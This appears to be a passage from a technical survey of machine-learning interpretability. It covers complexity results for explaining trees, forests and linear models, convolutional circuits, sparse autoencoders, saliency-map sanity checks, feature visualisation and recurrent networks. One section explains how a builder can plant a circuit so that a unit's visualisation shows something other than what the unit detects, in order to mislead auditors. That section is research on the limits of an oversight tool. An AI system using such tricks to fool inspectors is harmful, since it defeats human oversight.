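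| What are the Shapley scores? | P | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more computationally interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than networks on every question, and linear models are more interpretable than networks on the first three. Between trees and linear models, neither is more interpretable overall. For an ensemble of trees, the questions fall into the same classes as for a network.

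It may seem odd that a single tree, the standard example of a readable model, has an NP-complete entry. Suppose that a tree approves an applicant who has a job, savings, a guarantor and low debt. It has three leaves that refuse a loan, and to reach them the applicant would have to lose

- the job and the savings,
- the savings and the guarantor, or
- the guarantor and the low debt.

The shortest list has two items, so the minimum change is two. A sufficient reason has to block all three leaves, so it must contain at least one item from every list. Savings and the guarantor together do this, and no single item does. A program can easily check a proposed set by comparing it with each list. But a large tree can have thousands of overlapping lists, and no known method always finds the smallest set that contains an item from every list without the number of steps growing explosively.

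A linear model avoids this problem because its variables have a clear order of importance. Suppose a model answers yes if 5a + 3b + 2c is at least 6, and a, b and c are all 1 in the input. Fixing a alone guarantees a total of only 5, but fixing a and b, which have the largest weights, guarantees 8, so they are a smallest sufficient reason. Finding the share of inputs with a given answer is harder because it means counting the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. A program can still approximate this share efficiently for a linear model, but not for networks in general.

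Networks are hard to explain because they can imitate any logical circuit. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". A unit with the activation max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". Enough such units can encode any logical formula, so questions about the network become questions about the formula. A few layers are enough for all the hardness results in the table. However, Barceló's group found that, under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the size of the weights, the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

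The order of difficulty can also reverse when the question changes from local to global. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied the problem of finding the smallest set of variables that settles the prediction for every possible input. For a tree, this takes polynomial time because the set consists of every variable that can ever change the prediction. For a linear model, the problem is coNP-complete. A variable with a small weight matters only if the other weights can bring the total close enough to the threshold, and checking this may require searching through combinations of those weights.

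### Why a forest is harder than its trees

A forest can also encode a logical formula, as in the proof that the smallest equivalent tree is hard to find. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a similar construction for formulas made of alternatives, such as

(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃).

Each of the n alternatives becomes a small tree. This time the n − 1 extra trees always vote yes, so one true alternative is enough for a majority.

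With two alternatives, the forest has three trees. If all three variables are 1, the first tree votes yes, the second votes no and the third votes yes. The values of x₂ and x₃ are a sufficient reason for the forest's yes, although neither of the first two trees tests both on its path. If x₁ changed to 0, the first tree would switch to no and the second to yes, so the majority would still be yes. To find such a reason, a program has to track when one tree's yes replaces another's as the remaining variables change. Thirty remaining variables have about a billion combinations of values. A method that always found such a reason quickly could also quickly determine whether any formula of this kind is true for all values of its variables, which is a coNP-complete problem.

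*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that limiting the size of the trees leaves all five questions as hard as in the table. Limiting the number of trees can help. An exact method can try every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, discard the choices whose paths contradict each other, and count the votes for the rest. With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ choices. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each give a million choices, while 100 trees with 20 leaves each, the same total number of leaves, give about 10¹³⁰.

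For a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions therefore take polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree. The same paper recommends using fewer but deeper trees when explanations matter. This helps programs more than people, who would have to make sense of trees with 1,000 leaves. A forest with very few trees also loses much of the accuracy gained by voting.

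With linear models, an ensemble of only two is enough to make most of the questions hard. In one example, the ensemble outputs yes only if both members do. One member outputs yes if a weighted sum is at least 100, and the other if the same sum is at most 100, so the ensemble outputs yes only if the sum is exactly 100. Deciding whether any change to the input could produce a yes then means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly 100, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. For the smallest sufficient reason, the proof of the full Σ₂ᵖ difficulty needs five linear models.

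Merging networks does not lead to a harder class, because a program can quickly rewrite several networks as one larger network.

### When Shapley scores are easy

Whether Shapley scores are hard to compute depends on how the ensemble combines its trees. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional and baseline scores can be computed in polynomial time for single trees, linear regression, and ensembles that sum or average their trees' numerical outputs. This holds even for some models of correlated inputs that TreeSHAP does not cover. Conditional scores are NP-hard to compute for a single tree when the input distribution comes from a data set.

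Even baseline scores are NP-hard to compute for forests that vote. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a forest that outputs yes exactly when every clause holds and one extra variable, z, is 1. It then compares an input of all ones with a reference of all zeros. The score for z averages the effect of switching z from 0 to 1 over all subsets of the other variables, with the variables in the subset set to 1 and the rest to 0. These subsets produce every combination of values. Switching z changes the forest's output only if the combination satisfies the formula, so the score is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

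Baseline scores are also intractable to compute for networks with smooth "sigmoid" units and for recurrent networks. Both can represent a weighted vote, and deciding whether a given voter can never affect the result of such a vote is coNP-complete.

Whether a forest's scores fall in the easy or the hard class can depend on its software. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that scikit-learn, a widely used library, averages the trees' probability estimates instead of counting votes. Interventional scores for that average are in the easy class, but scores for the final yes-or-no answer are in the hard one.

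### Worst cases and real forests

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every forest, including forests built to encode a difficult formula, but a forest trained on medical records may be much easier to explain. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, since good tools now solve many practical cases.

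Izza and Marques-Silva used one such tool, a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their program translates the forest into a formula and starts with all input variables fixed. It frees one variable at a time and uses the solver to look for an input that matches the fixed values but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the variable stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again.

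In their example, three trees predict heart disease for a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. The majority vote stays the same whatever the values of circulation and weight, but it can change if either blocked arteries or chest pain is also allowed to vary. Blocked arteries and chest pain therefore form a sufficient reason. The program guarantees that nothing in this set is superfluous, but a different sufficient set could be smaller.

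In tests on forests of 100 trees, the program took less than a second per prediction on average for 29 of 32 data sets, on an ordinary laptop. It was faster than Anchor, a sampling method without such guarantees, on 96% of the inputs. However, the trees were only three to eight levels deep, so the results don't show how the program would perform on 500 unpruned trees.

Listing every reason for a prediction takes more work than finding one. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) lists them all by turning a forest into a logical circuit. The circuit also gives all the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction. Writing the vote as a compact circuit is quick, but rearranging the circuit so that a program can read the reasons from it is slow. The tests used forests of 15 to 100 trees, each with four levels.

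### Short calculations with long answers

An explanation that is easy to compute can still be too long to use. For example, a linear model might answer with the majority of 1,001 yes-or-no variables. When all the variables agree, a program can immediately find a smallest sufficient reason for the answer, but that reason contains 501 variables. With 11 variables, a smallest sufficient reason contains only six, but any six will do, so there are 462 equally small explanations. A person who sees one of them could easily conclude that the other five variables don't matter.

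Explanations can also be hard to compute for a model whose decisions people can easily understand. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that sets and lists of rules are considerably harder to explain than decision trees. Rudin's lending model, with its hundreds of short conditions, is such a set. One met condition is enough to explain a refusal, even though finding the smallest sufficient reason may be intractable. Barceló's group do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable, and these cases suggest that it does not always do so.

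Real forests can have long sufficient reasons too. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) found that these reasons contained an average of 21.5 of 34 variables for radar data and 12.3 of 21 for German credit records. When they accepted sets that settle the prediction for only about 95% of the possible values of the other variables, the averages fell to 2.9 and 3.2. For simplified networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, accepting 99% reduced the average from between 19 and 30 pixels to between 9 and 13, but the calculation took between 28 seconds and almost six minutes instead of about half a second.

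*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that similar approximate explanations are still hard to compute in the worst case for tree ensembles and networks, even though their guarantee is weaker. The percentages also count every combination of values equally, including combinations that never occur. A set that settles 95% of all conceivable loan applications could settle a much smaller share of the applications a bank actually receives.

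## Convolutional networks: layers of learned image features

A sufficient reason for an image label is a list of pixels, and a reader can learn little from even a short list about what the network detected. Image networks use patterns such as edges, curves and wheels, which they learn in training and build up layer by layer. Much of the research on these patterns concerns convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input.

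### One filter on a small patch

This patch of a greyscale picture is four pixels high and six wide, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 9 (white). It contains a bright stripe that shifts to the right in the bottom row.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
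| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The filter is a 3 × 3 grid, and each of its rows has the weights −1, 0 and 1. The network lays it over the top left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. Each row contributes −1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 8, so the total is 24. The network then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the sum. The filter fits into the patch in eight positions:

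| | 1st from left | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over rows 1 to 3 | 24 | 24 | −24 | −24 |
| Over rows 2 to 4 | 16 | 24 | −8 | −24 |

The total is positive where the picture gets brighter from left to right, and negative where it gets darker. The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually max(0, x), as in the exclusive-or network. This turns the negative totals into zeros, so only the left edge of the stripe remains. A pooling step shrinks the result, for example by keeping the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 24 and 0. The 24 means there is a left edge somewhere in the first block. Pooling discards its exact position, which helps the network recognise an object that has moved by a few pixels.

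A 224 × 224 pixel picture, a common input size, has 222 × 222 positions for this filter, so this filter alone takes about 444,000 multiplications.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a small network with stacked layers to classify handwritten digits. The first layer has 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. After pooling, a second layer applies 64 filters. Each of these covers all 32 maps at once, so it has 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 weights. After another round of pooling, 1,024 ordinary units combine the maps, and ten output units each compute a score for one digit. The network then converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the most probable digit.

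### Why a single weight has no readable meaning

A weight in a loan model applies to a named variable, such as income, but the inputs of an image network are pixels, and the same pixel may show a bird in one picture and the sky in the next. The nine weights in the example are still readable because they act directly on pixels and form an obvious pattern. Each of the 800 weights in a second-layer filter only sets how much a first-layer pattern counts at one position, so a person has to work out that pattern before interpreting the weight. In deeper layers, a person has to work out a longer chain of patterns.

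Even someone who has followed the chain may find that a unit has no single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. The researchers checked whether the unit was responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share, and found that it responded separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. When a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

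The same network also has a unit that responds only to cars. In the next layer, however, the car signal is spread over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah's group call this superposition, and think it saves units. Suppose that a network has to keep track of cats, dogs and cars with only two units, u₁ and u₂. A cat sets them to (1, 0), a dog to (0, 1) and a car to (1, 1). The next layer can recover all three:

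cat = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

dog = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

car = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

For a car, these correctly give 0, 0 and 1. The scheme fails when a cat and a dog appear together, because they also set the units to (1, 1), which the next layer decodes as "car". If such pictures are rare, this causes few errors. But a person who examines only the first unit finds that it responds to both cats and cars, and cannot make sense of it.

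A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A large layer can therefore store many more patterns than it has units, with only slight interference between them.

### Curves, dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

After thousands of hours studying individual units, Olah and colleagues nevertheless argue that most units or combinations of units are understandable. They also argue that people can read the connections between units as small algorithms, or circuits.

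Their main example is a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. These units get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A simple detector connects to a full detector of the same orientation through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, whose positive weights trace a curve. The full detector therefore adds up the evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. Pieces with the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce the full detector's response.

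Circuits in later layers combine larger parts. The car unit has positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and for wheels at the bottom. For dog heads, the network has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right, and the units for each direction suppress those for the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units detect features that nobody had thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which biologists had already found in animals' brains.

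In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested how well the label "curve" fits one of ten such units. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in a different orientation and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations are rare. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had seen no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

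Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look revealed faint curves in many images labelled as having none. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could change the activation by several standard deviations. The description "it detects curves" is therefore a good guide to how the unit responds to clear curves, but is less reliable for faint or slightly altered ones.

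The best evidence that the researchers understood the circuit is that they could rebuild it by setting the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximated the originals' responses to test curves over a range of radii and orientations. If the account had been wrong, the responses would probably not have matched this well, whereas a person can guess many activations correctly for the wrong reasons.

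Cammarata's group expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, though, and that this is usually possible for other families too. Some labels are still a matter of judgement. One unit in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until the researchers noticed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

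### Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its patterns in superposition, single units are the wrong things to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the patterns. It takes the list e of a layer's activations, computes a longer list z of feature values, and rebuilds the activations from z:

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c)

rebuilt e = W₂z + b

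Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping most values in z at or near zero. In the two-unit example, the formulas for cat, dog and car are the encoder. The decoder adds (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a dog and (1, 1) for a car. A person can then label three features instead of two mixed units.

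Researchers first used this method on language models. Gorton (2024) applied it to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that do not show up in any single unit. These detectors fill gaps in the known family, whose orientations Cammarata's group had found to be unevenly spaced. The method also split some units that respond to several kinds of pattern into features that respond to fewer.

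Recent work mostly concerns vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides a picture into patches, and has concentrated on whether the features mean anything to people. One common measure, according to *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), is the Monosemanticity Score, which rates the similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature. Another approach is to have a language model describe the feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers give the network a blank white image, artificially switch on one feature, and ask a connected language model to describe the picture. Because the image is blank, the description has to come from the feature and not from something that tends to appear alongside it.

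Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how well a feature's explanation predicts its activations. For each feature, they took these steps:

1. Divide pictures into 16 patches and have a model describe each patch in words.
2. Give a language model the descriptions and the feature's activations for five pictures that excite it strongly, and ask what the feature stands for.
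3. Give the language model this explanation and the patch descriptions of ten new pictures, half of them chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

They tried three types of autoencoder on three transformers and three sets of pictures. All 27 combinations rebuilt the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of the variation, but the average correlation for the explanations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Sparser types did not always score higher. The type that used under 1% of its features at a time did best, but the one that used about 20% did worse than the one that used about half. The scores also did not correlate strongly with the Monosemanticity Score, which is also meant to measure how interpretable a feature is.

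A low score may result from flaws in the patch descriptions or the language model. To check the method, the researchers gave a similar task to 16 people for two features, "branches" and "water". The people's average correlations were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 pictures, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few pictures the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. This is weak evidence that the language model can substitute for people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also warns that the usual training measures do not directly test whether features correspond to meaningful concepts.

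### Are the units of larger models easier to understand?

Larger models have more units, so they might be less likely to store several patterns in one unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million pictures and others from 400 million.

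Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then judged which of two new photographs excited the unit more. Some participants saw natural photographs as examples, and others saw images synthesised by a program. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, tested each unit with 30 people, and excluded participants who failed attention checks. More than 1,900 people took part.

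With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Guessing would give 50%, so 80% is what they would score if they knew the answer in about 60% of cases and guessed in the rest. People did no better with any other network than with GoogLeNet, the oldest, and did slightly worse with the newest designs, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both.

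These figures come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme photographs. With photographs from the 99th percentile of activations, people who had natural examples scored much lower, and people who had synthesised ones scored close to chance. Photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles made the task even harder.

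This casts doubt on how much people can learn about a unit at a glance. The images that excite a unit most show only its strongest responses. Most of its activations are weaker, and Cammarata's group had to study those carefully to make sense of them. Even Zimmermann's quick test is expensive to run on a whole network. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000.

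The experiment assumes that single units are the right things to study. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a network may spread its patterns over many units, in which case larger networks could have clearer features that this test would miss.

### Heat maps: which pixels matter

A heat map, or saliency map, explains one prediction by scoring the parts of the image. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class score S with respect to each pixel,

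∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter.

If the score for the striped patch is the sum of the eight filter totals after the nonlinearity, it equals 24 + 24 + 16 + 24 = 88. The gradients for the second row of pixels are −2, −2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. If the third pixel in that row becomes one step brighter, the score rises to 90. The pixels to the right of the stripe have gradients of 0 because the filter's totals there are negative, and the nonlinearity still turns them into zeros if those pixels change slightly.

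Grad-CAM works with the maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are closer to whole objects. Write Aᵏ for the map of pattern k and Z for its number of cells. The method first averages the gradient over each map and then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose the last layer has a map for wheels and a map for fur, each with four cells, and the weights for the class "car" are 0.5 for wheels and −0.4 for fur.

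| Cell | Wheels | Fur | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The map highlights the bottom left corner, where the wheel is. The map is coarse because each cell of the last layer covers a large block of pixels. It also doesn't show the reason, since the user sees the highlighted corner but not the words "wheels" and "fur".

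The plain gradient has many variants. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at each nonlinearity, which produces crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM map.

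### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a heat map cannot explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same when that learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, because it has learned no connection between pictures and their true labels.

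Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps for an image of a bird stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradients by the picture, so its shapes show through whatever the gradients are. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

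A one-layer network shows why random weights can still produce an outline. If the score is the sum of a filter's totals after the nonlinearity, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding totals are positive. In an even area, such as a clear sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo's group found that some heat maps looked strikingly like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training.

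*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images used. In its tasks, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The paper concludes that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

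The reply shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, so Adebayo's verdict on it was too general. But many photographs have one prominent object, and on those a guided map may look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. Passing the tests is not enough either, because plain gradients pass them, yet no method, including plain gradients, did well on images when Bilodeau's group tested whether the scores show how the output responds to changes.

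### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation, the method behind Zimmermann's synthesised images, shows what a unit responds to in general. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image x a little in the direction that increases the unit's activation a:

new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. For the 3 × 3 filter in the example, the result would have a black left column and a white right column, with a total of 27. The largest total for the stripe is slightly lower, at 24, because the pixels around the stripe are not quite black. The middle column would still be noise, because its weights are zero.

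In a deep network, the same procedure tends to produce repetitive patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or randomly shifting and rotating the image while the program runs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-chosen constraints can introduce their own bias.

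Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can make these images show anything. They took a unit F in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to something else, such as donuts. They then trained a detector E, whose output is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthesised images, and built a new unit

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

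with k a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. While a program is synthesising an image, E is 0 and A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. With such circuits on every unit of the last layer, the network's accuracy only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this trick to mislead an outside auditor.

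Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared each InceptionV1 layer's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the image synthesised for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of two different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. A synthesised image of a cat can therefore get a high score for "cat" without going through the steps the network uses to recognise a real cat.

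The researchers also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such images. Suppose that two units both reach their highest activation, 10, for the same image, and their lowest, 0, for another. For a photograph of a dog, one has an activation of 9 and the other of 1. Their visualisations are identical, so a person has no way to tell which unit has which activation. In general, a person who knows only the two extreme images and their activations can always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than

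(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2.

By the theorem, no other way of using this information has a better guarantee. This holds for neural networks in general and even for functions that only increase. The images are enough to answer the question only in trivial cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so synthesised images can still happen to be informative. It does not undermine the work on curve detectors, which also relied on photographs, drawn curves and the weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a similar practice, using synthesised images to form ideas about a unit and other methods to test those ideas.

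Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make the images more faithful in *VITAL*. Their program makes the activations in several layers resemble those caused by real pictures, instead of pushing one activation as high as possible. Suppose a pattern's activations at three positions are 0, 1 and 5 in the real pictures and 2, 9 and 4 in the synthesised one. The program matches them by rank, pulling the 2 towards 0, the 4 towards 1 and the 9 towards 5. This discourages repetitive patterns, which would cause too many high activations. For units inside the network, the program also gives less weight to activations that have little effect on the unit, such as those for the grass behind an animal.

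A separate model, CLIP, correctly classified 67% of the images VITAL made to show what the network ResNet-50 had learned, compared with 69% of real photographs and between 7% and 30% of the images from three earlier methods. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got higher ratings, and people who described them without a hint came closer to the right class.

Some of this clarity may come from the real pictures the program imitates. For a class, these are photographs of that class, so people could recognise it even if the network relied on something else to identify it. The ratings also compare VITAL with other synthesised images, not with natural photographs, from which Zimmermann's participants had learned more.

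## Recurrent networks: a state carried from step to step

A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one item of a sequence to the next, whereas an image network handles each picture separately. Recurrent networks process text, speech and sensor readings. Some game-playing agents, including one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, use them as memory.

### Four inputs worked by hand

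At step t, a simple recurrent network combines the new input xₜ with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and computes an output yₜ from the result:

hₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = Vhₜ

Here W, U and V are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is a nonlinearity. The parameters are the same at every step.

The exclusive-or network becomes recurrent if its own previous output takes the place of its second input. Call its two hidden units u and v, so that the previous output is p = u − 2v. The update is then

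new u = max(0, x + p)

new v = max(0, x + p − 1)

and the new output is new u − 2 × new v. Both units start at 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are:

| Step | Input | Previous state (u, v) | New state (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. If the first input had been 0, the final output would have been 0. But at step 4 the network no longer has access to the first input, which affects the output only by making the previous state (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). Neither number in that state stands for any single input.

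A person can still work out what these pairs mean because the example has two units and tidy weights. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network on the same task with a hidden state of 100 numbers, although the task only requires remembering "odd" or "even".

### Why memory makes a model harder to follow

The same input can have opposite effects, depending on what came before it. In the example, a 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 at step 3 and raises it from 0 to 1 at step 4, so a person must know the earlier inputs to predict what a 1 will do. Scoring each input's contribution doesn't avoid this problem, because Marzouk and colleagues proved that Shapley scores are intractable to compute for recurrent networks.

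Someone who gets the state wrong at step 2 of the example will get every later output wrong too, unless a second mistake cancels the first, whereas misreading one tree in a forest makes only one vote wrong.

Small errors in the state can shrink or grow with each step. If a person simulating a single unit with the update hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ gets h wrong by 0.01, the error after 50 steps is 0.00005 if λ is 0.9, but 1.17 if λ is 1.1. Whether it is safe to round, as people did with small linear models, therefore depends on the network.

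### The gates of an LSTM

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train because the training signal also fades or explodes over many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with memory cells. Each cell has a value c, and at every step the network updates it and the hidden state h:

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

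The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the cell's old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of a new value g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. Each gate lies between 0 and 1. The network computes the gates and g from the current input and the previous hidden state.

Suppose a cell tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening quotation mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so c becomes 1. For the letters that follow, f = 1 and i = 0, so c stays at 1. At the closing mark, f and i are both 0, so c returns to 0. In plain typed text the same character opens and closes a quotation, so the gates have to depend on the hidden state as well as on the character. They also have to be precise, because if f were 0.99 for each letter, c would fall to about 0.1 after 230 characters.

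Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs of several sizes to predict the next character of a text. An LSTM with one layer of 512 cells carries 1,024 numbers from step to step, the values of c and h for each cell. It needs roughly two million operations per character. At two seconds per operation, a person would need more than half a working year to process one character, and would have to keep all 1,024 numbers because any of them might affect a later prediction.

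### Cells that track quotations and line length

Karpathy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel, and found several cells with a readable role. One cell tracks line length by starting each line at a high value that slowly falls until the next line break. Others switch on inside quotations, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets after an "if", and one rises as the code becomes more deeply indented.

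The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training traced errors back over only 100. The researchers suspect that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise. They also found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which lets the cells hold a value for very long periods. In the first layer, most gates stayed at intermediate values, and the researchers could not explain why.

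The network seems to use its long memory. On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 1.08, compared with 1.20 for a model that uses only the previous 20 characters. Its advantage was clearest for characters that depend on distant text.

These cells are selected examples, however, and most units have no clear interpretation, as Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They also cite evidence that interpretable units are no more important to a network's performance than the rest, so studying only those units may give the wrong idea of how the network works.

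### Points where the state settles

Another approach treats the whole state as a moving point and looks for places where it comes to rest. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write F(h) for the speed and direction in which the state h moves, and have a program minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²,

starting from many states that the network visits in use. At a fixed point, q is 0 and the state stays where it is. Where q is very small, the state moves so slowly that it may as well be at rest.

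They illustrate the idea with a system of two numbers:

rate of change of h₁ = (1 − h₁²) × h₂

rate of change of h₂ = h₁/2 − h₂

The system has three fixed points. Two of them, (1, ½) and (−1, −½), are attractors, so a state near either one returns to it. The third, (0, 0), is a saddle point, where small differences fade in one direction and grow in another. A state that starts at (0.01, 0.01) ends up at the first attractor, and one that starts at (−0.01, −0.01) ends up at the second. The system can therefore store one bit, and a person can describe it without following the state's path in detail.

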